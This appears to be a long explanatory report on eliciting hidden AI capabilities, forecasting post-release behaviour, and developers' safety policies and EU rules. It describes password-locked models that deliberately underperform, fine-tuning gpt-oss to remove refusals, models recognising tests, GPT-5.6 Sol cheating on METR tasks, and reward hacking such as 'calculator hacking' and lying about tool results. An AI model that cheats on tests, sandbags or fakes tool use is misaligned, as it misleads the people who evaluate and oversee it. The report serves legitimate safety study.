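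Testers find it harder to reproduce what a tool connects to. Stein points out that ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool for it or gives it a browser or program that has the login details. An agent with access to a company's bank account can do things that it can't do in a test with imitation money, even if its skill is the same. New tools can also spread before a developer officially supports them. Somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their products in April and August 2025.

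### Searching more carefully

Evaluators can't try everything, but they can search methodically. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that its researchers use across their work. Before an experiment, they choose a baseline for comparison, decide how they will analyze the results and run a small pilot. They develop a prompt on one set of tasks and measure it on another, because a prompt adjusted to particular questions will look better than it is when tested on them. They look for major failures, such as an agent that can't operate its tools, and fix them before trusting a low score. They also try prompting techniques that might help and record the ones that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

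AISI describes elicitation as partly science and partly craft, and treats some items on the checklist as norms that are still developing. It also varies the effort to match attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Because this narrows the question, testers may be able to collect decent evidence about what a novice with an ordinary subscription could do, even if they can't say what the best-funded team could do.

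METR published similar guidance in 2024 as part of a collection on testing for dangerous autonomous abilities. METR says the guidance sets out priorities for "approximating the full potential capability of an AI agent", along with ways to check that a test is valid. The collection also outlines research on how large a safety margin testers should add for later improvements to agents. METR called the collection an early working draft and expected it to contain many mistakes.

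A checklist helps testers avoid known mistakes and remember known techniques, but they can't use it to determine when their search is complete. For example, a checklist written in 2020 would not have included making GPT-3 write out its steps.

### Models with a hidden ability

Evaluators can fine-tune a model briefly on the task itself instead of trying one prompt after another. Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to know how reliably this uncovers an ability that prompts have missed. Researchers knew of only a few natural examples, so they built models with abilities they had deliberately hidden.

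Greenblatt and colleagues trained each of these "password-locked" models on examples that showed good answers when the prompt contained a password and poor answers by a much weaker model when it did not. One programming model with 7 billion weights wrote good code if it saw the password, but otherwise imitated the mistakes of Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size. An evaluator without the password would have thought it a bad programmer. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

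Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a math problem. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must still have had the skill. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Examples from one subject also usually recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

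Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. On a task that involved explaining what was wrong with a faulty program, even good demonstrations left the models far below their hidden level.

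Evaluators who have no demonstrations but can recognize a good answer can use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts the task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, provided the locked model started from a high enough level. It worked less well in math, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at math that too few of the attempts were good enough to reinforce.

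Fine-tuning is least reliable at revealing a hidden ability when the model is better at the task than anyone who could write demonstrations and almost never shows the ability by accident. This was a remote concern for most abilities of a chatbot in 2024, but it is more pressing for models that solve problems no human has solved.

The experiments may also have made recovery look too easy. Greenblatt and colleagues hid the abilities behind a simple rule in fairly small models, while natural elicitation failures may depend on context in more complicated ways. In a toy version of the experiment, networks locked throughout training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked afterwards. The study also leaves out abilities that come from new tools, which fine-tuning the model alone would not reveal.

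### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or add a filter to it, but can't recall weights that people have already copied. OpenAI therefore tried to find out before release how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training software.

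The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, which it worked on using a command line and a browser.

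OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own model o3, which it had rated below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside group, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model had not reached High in either field.

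Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. However, the model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. Having the model imitate successful solutions and choose among several possible actions at each step added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest set. An attacker searching for flaws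 on a private computer might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably would not.

OpenAI removed the model's refusals, trained it for the dangerous tasks and used methods that few attackers could match, so a failure in these tests is much better evidence that the model lacks a capability than a low score from a standard prompt. Its failures in the network exercises are also some evidence, because a model that can't manage a simple practice network probably lacks skills it would need for a real one.

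The evidence still isn't conclusive. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that further pre-training on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. They attribute most of the security failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Better scaffolds and longer runs have sometimes fixed such problems in other models. The threshold was also close, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, released the month before, as High in biology. People who downloaded the weights can keep them, and may later apply better methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

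### Tests that the model recognizes

Even a thorough search is reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use. Evaluators can be less sure of this if the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

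Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it covers only cases in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice. Anthropic identified these cases by examining the model's internal activity during its automated audits (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Neither figure shows that the model behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. cheema points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. But if a model is often aware that it is being tested, its behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in later use. In the example of the 300 trials, the model would believe it was being tested in nearly all the trials, but in only a minority of the million uses. Apollo Research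 (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently after release. It argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internals.

This matters more for tests of propensity than for tests of capability, because a model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. A capability test would mislead if the model deliberately did badly, and fine-tuning the model on good demonstrations is one defense against that.

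METR had a different problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its estimate of the time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

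| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. An attempt in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have done the task properly, so counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as success may overstate it. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect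 how often a model cheats, so the same model might have produced a more usable result with different instructions.

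## Can behaviour after release be forecast from tests?

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave once millions of people use it. The simplest forecast assumes that the failure rate in a safety test will also hold in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, checked this assumption for six models working as agents on long tasks. In each task, the agent came across something like a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use.

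This is surprising because the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its score substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. The failure rate in such a test therefore seems to depend partly on how well the model infers what the tester wants, so developers can't assume that the rate will be the same in ordinary use.

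### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a forecast that uses real conversations instead of invented tests, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
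2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a way of measuring each kind, and count. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain hateful content, they forecast a rate of about 20 per 100,000 after release.
5. After release, they measure real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

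Because the conversations come from real users, the new model is unlikely to classify them as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all items from ordinary tests.

The study covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern misalignment, such as lying about a tool's results. Another model graded every reply.

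### Successes and failures

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each kind of misbehavior would be as common as with the previous model.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. Only 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Those prompts produced no failures of that kind with any of the models, so they could not show a change in either direction.

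Forecasting the exact rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better or worse than that. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
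| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. To compare the two, the researchers gave each forecast p a score of

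−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

where K is the number of replies with that misbehavior and N is the total number of replies. A lower score is better, and means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. One very common kind, stating facts that the model had indicated were untrue, was enough to tip the average.

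Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes it hard to forecast more accurately than by assuming no change. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. OpenAI can't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

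Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not beat either of the simpler methods by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts, but not the assumption of no change. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors in their figures. Both corrections made their own method look worse, and its lead over the challenging prompts is now barely significant.

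### Calculator hacking

The new kind of misbehavior OpenAI discovered in GPT-5.1 after release was calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. If a user asks what a loan will cost, for example, the answer may appear to come from a web source when the model has only done arithmetic. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted.

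Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using conversations with GPT-5, and found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking in advance. This is encouraging because nobody would have needed to think of a test for it. But calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new misalignment they found in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, so we can infer little from this result about how many rarer problems the audit would miss.

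The simulation did much worse at forecasting how common the same behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the same rate as in GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations with real users. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference between the replay's rates and the real ones had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of the change in users' messages. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

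Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault came from generating the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem. A web search in April may return different pages from the same search in January, and an agent that edits files needs the files as they were at the time. OpenAI also can't run an untested model on live systems to find out whether it damages them.

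Their solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the coding agent Codex. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and some read-only network services. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. Without the extra information, the simulated run passed as the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. With all of it, the simulated run passed in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

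When GPT-5.4 replayed its own agent runs in this way, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real runs. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for a model already in use, but forecasting the next model's behaviour is harder. Williams and colleagues note that the record of the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

### Uses that the old model could not support

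Deployment simulation tests a new model on messages that people wrote to an old one, and people tend not to ask a model for things they expect it to get wrong. Before GPT-6 Astra, few users would have pasted in an unsolved cipher from 1809, so a sample of earlier conversations would probably contain hardly any such requests. Even if it contained one, the new model would write only a single reply, whereas deciphering the actual text took six hours.

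The sample also leaves out many of the customers most likely to find new uses. Apart from the separate experiment with employees' agents, the study excluded Codex, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the programming interface customers use to build their own agents. Williams and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what a model can do.

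OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model in use, not only misbehaviour. A developer could therefore look for replies in which the new model succeeds at something the old one got wrong. This would reveal some new abilities, because users sometimes bring a model problems that are too hard for it. It would miss abilities that depend on new tools or long runs, or that nobody has thought to ask for.

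For ordinary chat, however, even old messages can be a rough guide. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using the much weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the simulation still picked the better behaved of two models 64% of the time. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts without access to OpenAI's private data. The result also suggests that everyday conversations change slowly, even if the most advanced uses change quickly.

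OpenAI says deployment simulation also can't measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method alongside adversarial auditing, in which people try to provoke bad behavior, and monitoring of real use.

### Forecasting the worst query in a million

If a model gives no dangerous replies to 300 test queries, the result sets only a loose upper limit on how often it will give one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of queries by measuring how close each one came to producing the dangerous reply.

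A language model's output is partly random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer on a single attempt the query's elicitation probability, p. Because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, they can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for it to appear, even if that probability is one in a million.

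Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest p. To forecast how high p will go in a larger sample, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. For many kinds of random quantity, the share of queries with a score above ψ, written S(ψ), follows a simple rule at the top end:

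log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The constant a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in n exceeds has S(ψ) = 1/n, so it equals

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Converting back to probabilities gives

−log p = c × n⁻ᵏ

where k = −1/a and c is another constant. So each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor.

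Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the chance is about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A tester who read one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies.

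Small risks can also add up across many queries, as they do across repeated attempts at one task. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 86%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

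The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. Given the 72% success rate, some were probably wrong by a factor of thousands. These large errors were mostly about tiny probabilities, so they may matter less than their size suggests.

Calculating the probability of one sentence also ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit that information more than half the time. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes far more computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate each query's risk more efficiently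 and report reliable forecasts for new queries. Their check was mild, because the new queries were paraphrases from the same set of 309 questions, and there were only about twice as many new queries as there were tested queries.

All of these checks used queries that researchers had prepared, not queries from real use after release. The largest forecast covered a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a widely used model handles billions of queries a day. More importantly, the method relies on later queries resembling the tested ones. The top ten scores from last month's prompts may be of little use in predicting the effect of a technique that an attacker invents next month. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers also apply the method to live traffic, so they can update the forecast as users' behavior changes.

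### Forecasting better techniques and larger budgets

Deployment simulation and the extreme-value method forecast how a given configuration will behave, but not how much better people will get at using the model.

A related problem is predicting the abilities of larger models from smaller ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues took tasks on which small models did no better than chance when given a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned the models on them. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and fine-tuning on more data made it appear in even smaller ones. By extrapolating this trend back to no fine-tuning, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would manage the task. They tested the method on existing models and standard benchmarks. It predicts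 when a larger model will have an ability, but not what people will later do with the small one.

Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risks, tried to forecast the effect of future techniques directly. They looked for a trend over time in the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected for tools, prompts and scaffolds. They describe their estimates as very rough, and they mainly conclude that the existing data are insufficient.

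Forecasting is difficult partly because nobody knows how well the techniques combine. Suppose people discover four new techniques in the two years after a release, and each improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. If their effects multiply, the four together are worth a 625-fold increase (5⁴). If all four fix the same weakness, they may be worth little more than one alone. Eli and Joel therefore want experiments that combine techniques. They also want tests that measure dangerous abilities directly, because an average over many tasks may hide a large gain in a dangerous one.

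Forecasting the effect of a larger token budget looks easier, since the model and scaffold can stay the same. One simple method is to extend the trend from AISI's security tests. The gain from 10 to 50 million tokens was about 8 percentage points, with each doubling of the budget adding roughly 3.5 points. If that continued, three more doublings, to 400 million tokens, would add about another 10 points. But AISI measured results at its larger budgets and did not forecast them, and other results show how such a forecast could fail. On medical advice, scores stopped rising almost immediately. On the simulated company network, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who recorded only complete successes at 10 million would have had only zeros and no trend to extend. Counting how many of the 32 steps each run completed would give a much better starting point.

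Repeated attempts pose a similar problem. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hughes and colleagues that the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with the number of attempts. Forecasting success on a single task is harder than forecasting the rate across a whole set of requests, because when the chance of success is low, a few attempts will usually all fail. A small number of attempts therefore provides the least information about the tasks that a model would solve only with many more.

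### Which forecasts have faced a real release?

| Method | What it predicts | What it needs | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | How often a model misbehaves in single replies | Recent conversations, reliable graders, realistic tools | Yes, for three releases, two of them in hindsight |
| Extreme-value method (Jones and colleagues) | The risk from the worst of many queries | Hundreds of queries like the later ones, with a probability for each | No, only on generated queries |
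| Fine-tuning small models (Snell and colleagues) | Whether a larger model will manage a task | Several smaller models and training data for the task | No, only on models that already existed |
| Trend in techniques (Eli and Joel) | How much future tools, prompts and scaffolds will add | Dated measurements of past techniques | No |
| Extrapolation from smaller budgets | Success with more tokens or attempts | Runs at several budgets, preferably with partial scores | No, only controlled tests |

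Only one method in the table has been checked against real use, and it forecasts propensity in everyday chat. The methods that might forecast new capabilities have much weaker support, partly because they are harder to check. OpenAI was able to compare its GPT-5.4 forecasts with conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. But a forecast of what better scaffolds will add in two years takes two years to check, and someone must keep looking for better scaffolds after most users have moved to a newer model.

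## What do safety policies and laws require after release?

Forecasts of what people will get a released model to do are unreliable, so it matters whether anyone has to test the model again after release. A rule can require a new test when the developer retrains the model, when a fixed time has passed, or when somebody finds a better way to use the model. A rule that covers only retraining doesn't require a new test when users get better at using a model whose weights haven't changed.

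### What the companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks. A typical policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules reviews mainly by date. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model on public sale at a cut-off date no more than 30 days before publication, so Anthropic reviews older models again even if they haven't changed. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed publicly, and within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses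 significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

This list doesn't include the discovery of a better prompt or scaffold. If customers found one the day after a Risk Report, Anthropic could wait up to six months to address it, and the policy doesn't specify which elicitation techniques it must use when it does. An earlier version, from October 2024, came closer to covering such discoveries. It required Anthropic to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. The original 2023 version set that interval at three months instead of six. It also called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a threshold.

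Anthropic loosened these rules because the three-month interval pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and because the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The strict schedule also didn't guarantee good elicitation. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, two years after Kojima and colleagues had measured how much it could improve models' performance. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

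Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, focuses mainly on a model's first release. Google assesses a new frontier model against its "Critical Capability Levels" before offering it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google checks whether a new assessment is needed at the end of a post-training run, using information such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, so a customer's new scaffold would not trigger the check.

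Google tries to allow for later improvements in advance. It aims to test models with the scaffolds and inference compute that people are likely to use, but acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. For example, if a score of 80 on some test marked the critical level, Google might set the alert at 60, leaving 20 points for improvements. That margin would be too small if a better scaffold raised the model's score by more than 20 points.

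OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to treating better elicitation as a reason to retest a model. OpenAI applies it to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover, including an old model offered under significantly different conditions, such as with fine-tuning or a major new feature. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and commits to following new techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. However, OpenAI decides when reassessment is needed, and it could meet this commitment by improving the tests for its next model without retesting the last one.

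| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a new evaluation | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable model | A new frontier model, or a later version with materially greater capabilities | A new model, a large gain in capability, or significantly different conditions of use |
| Does better elicitation by users count? | Not by itself, though the next Risk Report can take it into account | Not by itself, though Google can test more often if progress is fast | Partly, since OpenAI undertakes to follow new techniques |
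| If a model crosses a threshold | Anthropic discusses the threshold and its safeguards in a Risk Report | Google reviews the remaining risk and writes a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable | OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and also during development at the "Critical" level |

These consequences work better before a model is released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI could still decide how to release Astra and to whom. If users discover such capabilities in a released model, the developer has to add safeguards while people are using it, or withdraw it.

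Neither Anthropic nor Google promises to withdraw a model in that situation. Google may update its safety case when monitoring finds something new, and it may consider whether other companies sell similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It now commits to delays only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

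That argument has some force, but it leaves the decision with the company that would lose money by stopping. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk similarly criticizes Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

### Anthropic's reports under outside review

Anthropic's periodic reports have provided some information that testing at release did not. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use, and therefore revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

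METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

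A safety report is hard to rely on for long if it concludes that a model is safe mostly because the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. A better scaffold or a larger budget could weaken that argument without any change to the weights. Good safeguards would support the conclusion better, since they might still work if the model turned out to be more capable than its testers thought.

This was a fairly light review in which Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

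METR had also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research, in which models do the work of human researchers. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. METR received much more non-public information for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but disagreed about whether those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that they already had.

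Readers can't easily judge who was right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what it had to leave out.

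Outside review of this kind is mostly optional. Anthropic requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for one.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessment of a single model at its public release. A company may use a model internally for weeks before releasing it, and a review on a fixed date can cover models at every stage.

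### The European code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act legally requires some reassessment. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law.

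The Code contains much more detailed rules on elicitation than the company policies. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, which can include fine-tuning it or adjusting its scaffold, tools and computing budget. Their effort should match what people who want to misuse the model could realistically manage. Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

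The developer then has to update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. The Code gives examples:

- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred.
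- Evaluation methods have improved so much that the old results look unreliable.

Better elicitation can therefore count as a reason for a new assessment, even if the weights are the same. If the developer plans to make the change itself, such as by adding a tool, it has to finish the update before offering the changed model. If the change comes from outside, the developer has to finish the update within a reasonable time after learning of the change.

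Developers also have to monitor their models after release and give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions. They must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but can skip this if, among other exceptions, the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do, such as the tools it can reach. A developer might claim this exception whenever it hasn't retrained the model. That would be hard to reconcile with the Code's examples of new tools and larger budgets, but the AI Office would have to notice and object. The public usually can't check such a claim because the full reports are confidential.

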